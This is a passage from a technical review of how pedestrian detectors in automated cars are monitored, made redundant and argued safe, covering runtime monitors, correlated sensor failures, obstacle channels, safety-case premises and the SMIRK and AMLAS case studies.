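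Another option is to monitor how the detector behaves over time. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents FAME, which turns safety requirements written in temporal logic into small monitoring programs. In the paper's test, the confidence score for a pedestrian within 30 m had to exceed 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1 percent as much computing time as the detector.

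The evaluation used 200 simulated scenarios. The detector broke the requirement in 31 of the 100 difficult ones, which included rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. The monitor, FAME, caught 29 of these failures. In one, the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames while the car drove into low sun, and FAME raised an alarm because a person it had been tracking had disappeared.

The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary scenarios, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6 percent of scenarios. If each scenario lasted a minute, that would be about two false alarms an hour. The detection rate looks better than it would in an independent test, because they defined a failure as a breach of the same requirement that the monitor checks.

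In the two failures that FAME missed, the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose an additional rule that a real pedestrian must never receive such a label. Engineers could use this rule to find errors in simulator tests, where the true class of each object is known. The monitor in a car on the road lacks this information, so it would still need some other sign that the label was wrong.

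### When novelty detection can be learned

Better scores may reduce these errors, but what an algorithm can learn from familiar examples alone is mathematically limited. Fang, Li and colleagues investigated those limits in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call novelty detection learnable if an algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as its training set grows. The algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and novel inputs under consideration, without seeing any novel examples.

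Researchers have proved that no method can always learn to detect unfamiliar inputs well from familiar images alone if there are no restrictions on what the inputs may be. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. For example, a blurred brown shape could be either a pedestrian in a brown coat or an escaped bear. The best answer depends on how often each occurs, which can't be learned from training images without bears.

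Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and an input in a gap could be familiar or unfamiliar without the training set being any different. The algorithm has to treat the input the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Fang and colleagues prove a version of this for models of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar.

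They also identify conditions under which learning is possible. One is that the number of possible inputs is finite and the model is flexible enough to represent almost any rule. The number of possible digital images is finite, but at about 10 to the power 15 million frames, it is so large that this guarantee has no practical value for a car.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) obtains more favourable results by assuming a gap between familiar and novel inputs. If every novel input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, an algorithm can accept any input within τ of a training example. It will never accept a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the familiar region.

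That region may take an enormous number of examples to fill. If ten evenly spaced examples cover the range of one feature, covering every combination of 20 features takes 10²⁰ examples. Real data may occupy a much smaller region, which could help explain why practical methods work better than the worst case suggests. However, nobody has shown that a gap exists between familiar and unfamiliar views of a pedestrian. If a pedestrian puts on a bear costume one piece at a time, there is no obvious point at which the images become unfamiliar.

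These theorems concern guarantees across a range of possible worlds, so they do not rule out a monitor that works well on particular roads. Fang and colleagues count only inputs from unknown classes as novel, which leaves out known objects in new conditions, such as a pedestrian in strange light. Garov and Chaudhuri's broader definition can also cover these cases. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one method to work everywhere. A manufacturer therefore has to state which kinds of novelty its monitor should detect and test the monitor on examples of each.

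### Detectors that take their classes as text

Open-vocabulary detectors could avoid the need for a fixed set of classes. They learn from large collections of images paired with text and convert both into lists of numbers that can be compared. A user types a prompt such as "pedestrian" or "mattress", and the detector marks the parts of the image that match it best. Vision-language models, which combine image and text processing more generally, can also describe a scene or answer questions about it.

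Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, tested such detectors on 179 images from LostAndFound, each with one labelled object on the road. Because nobody can name an unknown object in advance, they used general prompts. The table gives the results for two of the detectors:

| Prompt | Grounding DINO | YOLO-World |
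|---|---|---|
| "object" | 154 found, 1,888 false | 22 found, 0 false |
| "object on the street" | 162 found, 2,033 false | 133 found, 197 false |
| "obstacle on the street" | 118 found, 1,562 false | 9 found, 1 false |
| "something on the street" | 100 found, 2,400 false | 40 found, 71 false |

A conventional detector found only 37 of the objects, so training on text and images helps. But changing only the word "object" to "obstacle" in the prompt reduced the number of objects YOLO-World found from 133 to nine. Grounding DINO was less sensitive to the wording but produced about ten false detections per image. Some of these may be real objects that had no label. A score threshold higher than the 0.1 used here would remove others, along with some correct detections.

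Mütze and colleagues also painted thousands of artificial objects into the same scenes. An object's position affected detection more than its type, and in some scenes the detector missed the object almost every time. If this also holds for real objects, it would help testers, who can vary positions systematically but cannot list every type of object.

Prompt wording also affects the detection of familiar objects. *OV3D-Bench* (Gladkova, Peri and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors that estimate an object's position and size in three dimensions from a single camera. Changing one detector's prompt from "car" to "a detailed high-resolution photo of a car", with similar changes for other classes, reduced its average precision from 18.6 to 5.4 percent. Five detectors located the same ordinary vehicle well but disagreed about whether it was a truck, a railed vehicle or something else.

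Gladkova and colleagues also criticise a common way of scoring these models, in which the tester gives the detector only the names of classes present in each image. A detector in a car would not have this list. Because the list prevents the detector from reporting an absent class, the test hides many false detections. In one collection of indoor scenes, this method nearly doubled a detector's score.

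They conclude that naming objects is a bigger problem than locating them. A wrong name would often be harmless for braking, but their results give little reason to rely on these detectors for finding objects. On Argoverse 2, a collection of street scenes, the best detector located only 33 percent of labelled objects, even when any class name counted and the boxes had to overlap only slightly. Estimating three-dimensional boxes from one camera is harder than drawing boxes in an image, so this result does not apply directly to the example car's detector.

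Speed is another obstacle. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) describes large models such as OWLv2 as impractical to run on vehicles with limited hardware, but useful for labelling training images. YOLO-World is designed to be faster, but it was the model most sensitive to wording in the LostAndFound test.

General language models can be slower still. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tested four of them in a system that turns spoken commands into vehicle controls. Some answers took under 0.1 seconds and others many seconds. During a three-second delay, the example car would travel 42 m, more than twice its stopping distance. The test did not involve object detection. Newer models or dedicated hardware may be faster, but a manufacturer would still need to establish a reliable upper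 limit on the delay.

A prompt such as "pedestrian" does not remove the specification problem, because the model still has to connect the category to pixels using what it learned from examples. Feakins and colleagues point out that a carmaker that buys a general-purpose model has little control over those examples. The carmaker may therefore be unable to check whether they meet its requirements for wheelchair users or dark streets.

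When an open-vocabulary detector is used to find unfamiliar inputs, its prompt contains part of the specification. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gave such a detector manually written lists of normal and unusual road scenes, including "a buckboard wagon traveling on a public road alongside vehicles". Someone has to think of these scenes in advance, just as testers have to think of the attributes in a description of the operating domain. A general prompt such as "obstacle" avoids the list, but the result depends on what the model has learned to associate with that word.

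Prompts are still easier to change than a fixed set of classes. After electric scooters appeared, a developer could have added "person on a scooter" without collecting thousands of new images. Since a small change in wording can greatly affect detection, the manufacturer would have to treat the new prompt as a new version of the component and repeat its tests.

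## Keeping recognition errors from causing harm

A car can be safer than its pedestrian detector if another part of the car prevents a collision when the detector fails. A second sensor may detect the person, or a simple program may brake for anything in the lane. The car can also keep more distance than the detector's bounding boxes indicate, or slow down where the detector is unreliable. How much these measures help depends mainly on whether they fail at the same time as the detector.

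### Misses that two channels share

Suppose the example car gets a radar with its own software and brakes if either the camera channel or the radar channel reports a pedestrian. Each channel misses one person in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same person in one case in a million (0.001 × 0.001). If 5 percent of each channel's misses have a cause that also makes the other channel miss the person, both miss one person in 20,000 (0.05 × 0.001), which is 50 times as many.

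Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general form for two channels with the same small miss rate p and a correlation ρ between their misses:

probability that both miss ≈ ρp + p²

When ρ is much larger than p, the first term dominates, so reducing each channel's miss rate tenfold reduces joint misses only tenfold, not a hundredfold.

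Channels can fail together even if they share no faulty part, because some encounters are hard for both. Eckhardt and Lee made this argument about programs that separate teams write for the same task. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) summarises their conclusion that engineers cannot assume independence as a matter of principle. In their model, an input's difficulty is the probability that a program developed for the task will fail on it. Suppose 2 percent of encounters are hard, each channel misses 5 percent of the hard ones, and neither misses any others. Each channel then misses one in 1,000 of all encounters. Even if the two channels' misses are independent within the hard encounters, both channels miss one in 400 of those, or one in 20,000 of all encounters.

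Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs developed by different methods, which may find different inputs difficult. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties of an encounter for channels A and B, and p_A and p_B are their average values, then

probability that both miss = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same encounters tend to be hard for both channels. If the 2 percent of encounters that are hard for the camera overlap only by chance with the 2 percent that are hard for the radar, the covariance is zero and the joint rate returns to one in a million. If they do not overlap at all, the covariance is negative and the two channels never miss the same person. Engineers therefore look for sensors with different weaknesses. Dark clothing at night is hard for a camera but does not affect a radar, whereas a parked van hides a child from both.

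### How often sensors and networks fail together

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same street scenes and recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last column below is the product of the two miss rates, which is the share of objects both detectors would miss if their misses were independent.

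| Objects | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10 to 30 m away | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| Pedestrians at any distance | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% |

These miss rates are far too high for a braking system, partly because the labels include distant and heavily hidden objects and each frame counts separately. The comparison between the last two columns is more useful. Within 10 m, the two detectors jointly missed nearly twice as many objects as they would have if their misses were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16. With the same correlation, two channels that each miss one person in 1,000 would both miss about one in 6,200. The correlation could be higher for channels this good, because most of their few remaining misses may be shared. Cao and colleagues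 also had no information on light or weather, so their figures do not show how either affects the correlation.

Radar and lidar have shared weaknesses too. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the software for both sometimes fails to separate a stationary object from the background, so both can miss it at once. Using sensors that work on different physical principles reduces such common causes of failure but does not eliminate them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes faults that occur before the system combines the data, such as a frozen image or a delay, and sensors that have shifted out of alignment. If a camera has turned by one degree, a person 20 m away appears 35 cm to the side of their true position, although the camera's images look normal. Berk (2018) listed the dependence between errors of different sensor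 types among the problems not fully solved, and the measurements by Cao and colleagues cover only one pair of sensors.

Adding a second network to the same camera helps less. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks to classify handwritten letters or small photographs and found that the correlation between the two networks' errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Even at 0.57, a second network prevents less than half of the first one's errors. Changing the network's architecture made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate images lowered the correlation most, but it also made each network less accurate. These were simple tasks, so the exact values may not apply to recognizing pedestrians.

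Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran five detectors of different designs on images from a driving simulator. One detector was wrong on 19.4 percent of objects, counting both misses and false detections, and all five were wrong on 4.4 percent. If five detectors with the first one's error rate made errors independently, all five would be wrong on only 0.03 percent. Similar designs shared more errors. Two versions of YOLO were both wrong on 15.6 percent of objects, compared with 7.1 percent for two unrelated designs, one of which was the least accurate of the five.

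### What redundancy does not save

Redundant channels could reduce the enormous road tests that low miss rates require, provided engineers can show that the channels are independent. They would show that each channel misses at most one person in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, and then multiply the channels' miss rates. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) accepts dividing a target between channels only with an analysis showing independence or a statistical model that allows for dependence.

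Suppose that in 60,000 encounters the camera misses 60 people and the radar detects all 60. By the rule for failure-free tests, the radar misses at most 3/60, or 5 percent, of the people whom the camera misses, so the joint miss rate is at most 5 percent of one in 1,000, or one in 20,000. But 60,000 encounters without a joint miss would support the same claim without any analysis of the separate channels. Gottschalk and colleagues also show mathematically that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system. Engineers can save testing only if they have other reasons to believe that the channels fail separately, such as the physics of the sensors.

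The benefit also depends on how the car combines the channels. Braking when either channel reports a pedestrian reduces misses, but the car then also brakes for either channel's false detections. SMIRK requires detections from both sensors, since its radar has to find an object before the camera image goes to the detector. This suppresses ghost braking, but a miss by either sensor prevents braking. If two channels combined this way each missed one person in 1,000, together they would miss up to one in 500.

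Many systems combine data from several sensors in one network, which does not by itself provide redundancy. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) reports that the camera–lidar detectors of the time found no objects when all lidar points were missing, even though their cameras still worked. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for two complete channels, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, either of which could drive the car safely if the other failed. Mobileye contributed to that paper and has a commercial interest in its conclusion because it sells camera-based driving systems. Still, separate channels let engineers count the failures of each one.

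### Braking for anything solid

An obstacle channel avoids the learned detector's weaknesses by detecting objects without classifying them. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) adds such a channel to ordinary self-driving software. The channel uses lidar and a geometric algorithm with no learned parts, and it triggers a safe response when the main software misses an obstacle that the car might hit.

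They leave out the class because staying out of each of the areas O₁, O₂, … that the obstacles occupy is the same as staying out of their union. The car can therefore avoid a collision without knowing where one obstacle ends and the next begins, or what either of them is. It does need a strict limit on how far the channel may overestimate distances, but underestimates only make it drive more cautiously.

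The algorithm works up a column of lidar beams, calculates the slope between each point and the next, and reports an obstacle wherever the slope changes by more than 10°. On a flat road the slope is 0°. If two neighbouring beams hit an upright surface, the slope between their points is 90°, so it has risen from 0° to 90° in at most two steps. At least one of those steps must be 45° or more. This proves that the algorithm will report the surface, but no comparable proof exists for a learned pedestrian detector.

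The guarantee holds only if the beams return from the first solid thing they hit, at least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle, and the obstacle is wide enough. For the lidar that Bansal and colleagues use as an example, the minimum width is 17 cm at 75 m and about 5 cm at 20 m. If its 64 beams were evenly spaced, at least two of them would hit any upright surface taller than about 25 cm at 20 m.

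Weather is a greater limitation. By their rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth (from 75 m to 7.5 m) and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth (75 cm). With half a second of delay, the example car can stop within 7.5 m from about 28 km/h, but in dense fog the guarantee is practically worthless.

An obstacle channel that ignores classes can brake for harmless things, because a plastic bag, a cloud of exhaust or a low branch can all reflect laser light. Suppose the fleet whose detector misses one pedestrian in 100, and so has 100 collisions a year, adds a channel that would prevent 90 of them but brakes hard for something harmless once every 1,000 km. If the fleet has a million cars that each drive 15,000 km a year, they will brake falsely 15 million times a year. If one in 100,000 of these false brakings leads to a rear-end collision, the channel causes 150 collisions a year to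 prevent 90. Hitting a pedestrian usually does more harm than a rear-end collision, so the channel might still be worth having, but to decide, the manufacturer would need to know how often it prevents collisions and how often it causes them.

One remedy is to let the obstacle channel brake only at the last moment, when the car would otherwise hit something solid, and to leave earlier and gentler reactions to the learned detector. This is safer than letting the detector veto braking for objects it recognises as harmless. A veto would make the car depend on the learned component again, because a detector that mistook a child in a white rain cape for a plastic bag would cancel the braking.

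Waiting until an object is in the lane can leave too little distance to stop, as the Tempe crash shows. Uber's software placed the woman partly in the car's path only when she was about 29 m away, too close for the car to stop within Uber's braking limits. An obstacle channel that reacted only to objects in the lane would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 40 km/h but not prevented the collision. To prevent it, the channel would have had to predict that she would keep walking, which it could have done from her successive positions without classifying her.

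When a person is standing still at the kerb, the system has no movement to extrapolate, so classification still matters. Bansal and colleagues agree that classification supports prediction and planning, and claim only that avoiding an obstacle does not require it. An obstacle channel also cannot react to hazards that are not obstacles, such as a flooded road, a red light or a police officer's raised hand.

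### Leaving room for error

If the detector finds a person but draws the box badly, the software can compensate by enlarging the box. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) defines a detection as safe if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled box. A planner that never enters the predicted box then cannot hit the person. The usual overlap score does not measure containment, because it also accepts boxes that leave part of a pedestrian outside.

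Their method measures how much each predicted box in the training images would have to grow to contain its label. In their illustration the largest factors are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height, so the car enlarges every box by those factors while driving. They then prove with a theorem-proving program that the enlarged boxes always cover the pedestrians, given four premises:

- Whatever holds for the detector's behaviour on the training images also holds throughout the operating domain.
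- On the training images, the enlarged boxes always cover the labels.
- On the training images, the labels always cover the pedestrians.
- If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

In the proof, the last three premises imply that the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrians in the training images, and the first premise extends this result to pedestrians on the road. Cheng and colleagues initially left out the premise about labels and noticed only because the proof failed without it.

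They call the first premise extremely strong, and no real detector satisfies it. It assumes that nothing on the road will surprise the detector, which is what a manufacturer has to establish. A weaker premise would support a more modest claim. If engineers measure the growth factors on 9,999 independent detections kept out of training, and the next detection comes from the same distribution, the chance that it needs a larger width factor than any of them is at most one in 10,000. The same holds for height. This claim is statistical, depends on representative data, and does not cover people who get no box at all.

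Enlarging boxes also makes the car more cautious. A box 50 cm wide becomes 95 cm wide, so a pedestrian standing 20 cm outside the lane appears to be in it. If the car estimates distance from the height of the box, enlarging the height by a factor of 1.2 makes a person 20 m away appear to be 16.7 m away. This protects against boxes that are too short, but the car brakes earlier than it has to.

A developer who kept the usual scoring rule would reject the method, because even a perfect box enlarged by these factors has an IoU of 1 / (1.9 × 1.2), or 0.44, below the usual threshold of 0.5. Researchers have therefore proposed scores based on how dangerous an error is. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses a score that penalises boxes only lightly for being too large or too close, and finds that conventional measures penalise camera-based detectors much more heavily than this score does.

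### Monitors and fallbacks

Engineers can also surround a component they cannot verify with simpler components that they can verify. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe this architecture in their templates for safety arguments. Guards detect problems, and a recovery function returns the system to a safe condition. An environmental guard checks the surroundings, for example by using a light sensor to detect when it is too dark. A health guard checks the model, for example by changing the input slightly to see whether the answer changes. A behaviour guard checks the outputs against permitted limits, such as a maximum speed in rain.

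In their example, the guards contain no machine learning, because engineers need more confidence in a guard than in the component it monitors. This limits what a guard can detect. A light sensor detects darkness reliably but not a man behind a mattress, and the novelty alarms that might respond to him rely on machine learning and are unreliable. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that the same situations may be difficult for both guard and detector, and that a guard intervening too readily can make the wider system less safe.

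Guards work best for conditions that persist and that a simple sensor can measure. The example car needs 19 m to stop from 50 km/h and 8.5 m from 30 km/h. If fog cuts the detector's reliable range to 15 m, the car can stop in time from 43 km/h but not from 50 km/h. Lowering the speed helps against late detection, whatever the cause.

Restricting the operating domain applies the same idea in advance, but for emergency braking the restriction can do harm. Switching the system off in the dark prevents ghost braking but also leaves people unprotected, because the driver of the example car will carry on without it. A driverless car can avoid this problem by not driving in the dark.

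### When stopping is dangerous

A stationary train is usually safe because signals keep other trains away from it, but a car has no such protection. A driver travelling at 120 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 120 m to stop, so a car that halts in a motorway lane just beyond a crest is in serious danger. Stopping on a level crossing, in a smoke-filled tunnel or in front of an ambulance can be just as bad.

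Hard braking can itself cause a collision. Suppose another car follows the example car at 50 km/h with a gap of 11 m, and its driver again takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the example car brakes at 8 m/s², the other car hits it with a speed difference of about 43 km/h. If it slows at 3 m/s², the other driver can stop in time. Full braking therefore makes sense when the car has found a person in its path, but gentler braking is more appropriate when a monitor flags an unfamiliar image.

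Pulling over is often safer than stopping in the lane, but it relies on the perception system that may have just failed. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then dragged her about 6 m while trying to pull over. A fallback that moves the car needs separate evidence that both the path ahead and the space under the car are clear.

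### What a human supervisor can catch

Companies often name a human as the last safeguard, either in the driver's seat or in a remote control room. The human can help only if there is enough time to react. If a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car reaches her in 1.4 seconds, before a supervisor with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds has touched the brake.

Even with more warning, the supervisor may not intervene in time. Suppose the pedestrian is standing in the lane and visible from far away. The supervisor needs about 37 m to react and stop the car, but an automated system that works perfectly may not brake until she is 21 m away. At 37 m, the supervisor cannot tell whether the system has missed her or is about to brake, and a supervisor who waits to find out can no longer stop in time. A system that brakes early and gently, or displays what it has detected,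 would be easier to supervise.

Human supervision is also limited by attention. If a system misses one pedestrian in a million and encounters 20 an hour, it makes one such error every 50,000 hours on average. Someone supervising it for 2,000 hours a year would see one error every 25 years, and would have to be alert at that moment. The Tempe operator was looking at her phone while supervising far less reliable software. People are more useful for problems that develop slowly and remain visible, such as smoke in the distance, a closed road or a car that has stopped and cannot determine how to continue.

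### Driving without an object list

All these measures are harder to apply if the software never lists objects. In end-to-end driving, one learned model takes in camera images and produces a planned path or commands for steering and braking. Developers train it largely on recordings of human driving. It can pick up cues that nobody labelled, such as the way a pedestrian leans before stepping off the kerb, and it doesn't lose information by reducing a scene to boxes.

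Such a model may have no box to enlarge and no class or track to check for consistency. Testers can still check the stopping-distance requirement by observing whether the car starts to brake at least 19 m before a pedestrian. But they cannot easily tell whether it braked for the pedestrian or for the brake lights of the car in front. Some models can also output boxes as an explanation, but a correct box is weak evidence because the part of the model that chooses the path may not use it.

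Waymo and Nvidia both say that they keep checks separate from their learned driving models. In December 2025, Waymo described an onboard layer that validates the paths its learned driver generates. In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a conventional driving system runs alongside the company's end-to-end model in a new Mercedes-Benz, and that an evaluator switches to the conventional system when confidence in the model is too low. The companies' own descriptions do not include how often the checks miss a dangerous path.

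The benefit of such a check depends on where its information comes from. A program that tests only whether a path is smooth and within the speed limit will approve a path that leads through a pedestrian. To reject that path, the program needs obstacle data from an input channel or its own detector. If the data comes from the same learned model, the program will tend to miss the same people the model misses. An evaluator that relies on the model's confidence can also fail because models can be confident when they are wrong.

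Academic criticisms of less radical designs apply even more strongly to end-to-end models. Bansal and colleagues object to software that does not clearly separate navigation from collision avoidance, because developers then cannot verify the safety-critical part separately. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that if a single network processes all the sensor data, engineers have no separate channels to test and must test the whole network, which requires a lot of data. Adding an independent obstacle channel to an end-to-end model would partly answer both objections, since engineers could verify that channel separately, but the car would still depend on the model alone to respond to a child who has not yet left the pavement.

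## The safety argument and its premises

Test results, monitors and backup channels each provide evidence about one part of the example car. To conclude that the whole car is acceptably safe, the manufacturer has to connect them in an argument, which forms the core of the safety case. The argument has six premises:

1. A car whose perception component meets its requirements is acceptably safe.
2. The training and test data represent the operating domain.
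3. The model meets its requirements on the test data.
4. The model performs about as well on the road as on the test data.
5. The rest of the car, or the driver, keeps most of the remaining errors from causing harm.
6. The manufacturer notices in time when a change makes one of the other premises false.

The first premise depends on the fifth, because the requirements can allow more misses if a backup catches most of them. The table gives typical evidence for each premise and an example of a defeater, which is a fact that would make the premise false or its evidence worthless.

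| Premise | Evidence offered | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements suffice | Hazard analysis, braking calculations, simulated drives | The analysis left out people lying in the road |
| 2. Data represent the domain | Coverage figures, comparison with traffic and accident statistics | Nobody in the data carries an umbrella |
| 3. Model meets requirements on the data | Results from independent testers | Training images leaked into the test set |
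| 4. Performance carries over | Tests in cities kept out of training, road trials | The miss rate doubles in the next city |
| 5. Errors are contained | Tests of the backup in encounters where the camera fails | The same parked van hides a child from camera and radar |
| 6. Changes are noticed | Monitoring, incident reports, repeated tests after updates | No monitor measures a slow shift in the camera's alignment |

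Running the model on data can settle only the third premise. The others concern the road, the rest of the car or the future, so engineers must support them partly by judgement. The argument fails if any one of the six premises is false, however good the evidence for the others. For example, the two collisions in SMIRK's 25 simulated drives with a pedestrian count against the first premise and not the third, because the detector had met its requirements.

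### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building such an argument while developing the component. A group at the University of York published it as guidance in 2021, and Paterson and colleagues describe the current version, using stop signs as their example.

In stage 1, engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements apply to the component, and state them without yet mentioning machine learning. In the example, the component must detect a stop sign in 95 percent of frames where one is within 80 m, and estimate its position to within 1.2 m.

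Stage 2 turns these into requirements for a model. Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction. This translation is a weak point, because mean average precision doesn't measure missed frames or distance in metres. Two models with the same score can miss different numbers of signs, so engineers have to show separately that a score of 0.90 guarantees that the model meets the original requirements.

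Stage 3 concerns data, which must be relevant to the operating domain, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the car will drive in Britain but the images come from Germany, so the developers remove signs that British roads do not have. They also find too few images of heavy rain and add artificial ones. Each change needs its own justification. For the added images, the developers must show that artificial rain affects the detector as real rain does.

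In stage 4, developers train candidate models, record the reasons for their choices in a log, and test the candidates on internal test data. In stage 5, other people test the chosen model on data that the developers have not used. These data should contain an unusually large share of difficult cases.

Stage 6 covers installation in the real system. A car's computer may store the model's parameters with less precision than the developers' machines, for example, so engineers have to repeat the tests on that computer. The 2021 version, which SMIRK followed, based this stage on operational scenarios and a log of erroneous behaviour. The current version relies on a log of deployment assumptions and on monitoring throughout the component's life. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that, while in use, was found to have classified a sample correctly but marked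 too little of the tissue. Its developers had not foreseen this hazard and had to go back to the hazard analysis from stage 1.

Each stage also has an argument pattern, a diagram of claims and evidence with blanks for the details of a particular system. The pattern for stage 5 contains separate claims that the testers were independent, that the model passed the tests, that the test data suit the operating domain and that the test platform resembles the real one. A developer who has only a good test score can therefore see which claims still lack support.

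A completed pattern can still be a weak argument. In SMIRK's safety case, the final statement for each stage is little more than a list of documents, which a reader has to study to judge whether they support the claims. Paterson and colleagues offer the patterns as a safer alternative to copying arguments from another safety case, which can be dangerous if the arguments do not fit the new system. They also list three open questions: how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, how to justify the four data properties from a safety perspective, and how to keep the evidence valid throughout the component's life. These questions correspond to premises 1, 2 and 6, so AMLAS shows engineers where support for those premises belongs but not how to obtain it.

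### From missed frames to crashes

Premise 1 needs a link between errors in single frames and harm on the road. Salay and colleagues build it as a chain of probabilities. For each hazardous pattern of errors,

P(crash) = P(situation) × P(pattern | situation) × P(crash | situation and pattern)

where "|" means "given". Adding up the results for all patterns, plus an allowance for patterns that nobody has identified, gives an upper bound on the probability of a crash caused by perception errors. Every step between the test results and this bound is arithmetic, so a reviewer who doubts the total has to dispute a particular number or assumption.

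In the worked example, a car with a lidar detector approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h and processes 10 frames a second. If the approaching car stops braking for 0.48 seconds, or about five frames, at the worst moment, it can no longer avoid a collision. The tracker drops the stopped car only after nine consecutive misses, so a five-frame interruption in braking requires at least 14 misses. The approach lasts at most 55 frames.

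Salay and colleagues measured how often the detector missed the vehicle directly ahead in a public set of driving data. They ignored all other misses, which made no difference to this hazard. They also separated crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 m, from the rest, and added a margin for sampling error:

| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
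| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |
| Share of all scenes, at most | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting by these shares gives a bound of one hazardous pattern in about 10,000 approaches. If junctions were 500 m apart and the car met a stopped vehicle at every one, that would be one hazardous pattern in about 125 hours of driving. The calculation overstates the danger because it counts every such pattern as a crash.

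Crowded scenes contribute almost 90 percent of the total because 67 frames leave a wide margin of error, even though the detector's measured miss rate was lower in them. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured rate, the bound would improve to about one in 88,000 without any change to the detector. The calculation can therefore help a manufacturer decide which tests to run next. When developers retrain the detector, they have to update only the miss rates at the bottom of the argument.

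The bound is sensitive to its assumptions. If the tracker needed several detections before it followed the stopped car again, ten misses might be enough to cause a collision, and in uncrowded scenes ten or more misses are nearly 300 times as likely as 14 or more. The calculation also treats misses in successive frames as independent. Salay and colleagues concede that this is wrong for unusual cars, which the detector will probably keep missing after the first miss. If one stopped car in 1,000 were so unusual that the detector never found it, those cars alone would cause ten times as many hazardous patterns as the bound allows.

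The allowance for unidentified patterns is even harder to estimate. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from an official list of crash types that covers 99.4 percent of reported crashes involving light vehicles. But human drivers caused those crashes, and an automated system may crash in ways that people do not.

### SMIRK's domain and data

Borg and colleagues applied all six stages of AMLAS to SMIRK, so their safety case is a complete argument of this kind for a pedestrian detector. They made the operating domain as simple as they could. Besides the limits on road, speed and weather, the domain specifies that there is no other traffic, the sun is overhead, the sensors are clean and green fields line the road. The pedestrian is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

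The images show eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue. Each figure appears in 616 scripted scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, in front of a stationary car. The development data contain three adults, and the internal test data contain two others. The verification data contain a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker. The more than 200,000 verification images therefore show only three people in 1,848 scenarios. Even if these scenarios were independent, representative and free of failures, they could support only a claimed failure rate of at most one in 616 encounters.

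Borg and colleagues derived two machine-learning requirements from the two hazards, failing to brake and ghost braking. The component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision. It must also reject "false positive input that does not resemble the training data". These requirements can conflict, because a pedestrian in unfamiliar clothes may not resemble the training data.

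### The test results and the novelty check

More detailed requirements set numerical limits. The table shows the detector's results on the verification data, both alone and with its novelty check, a second model that rejects unfamiliar images.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With novelty check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
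| False positives per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The component also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, and its largest error was 12.8 cm.

Within 80 m, the novelty check reduced false positives from 330 to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972, so the component lost nine correct detections for every false positive it avoided. About 92 percent of the lost detections showed the construction worker, and all of them were within 50 m of the car, where a miss leaves the least time to recover.

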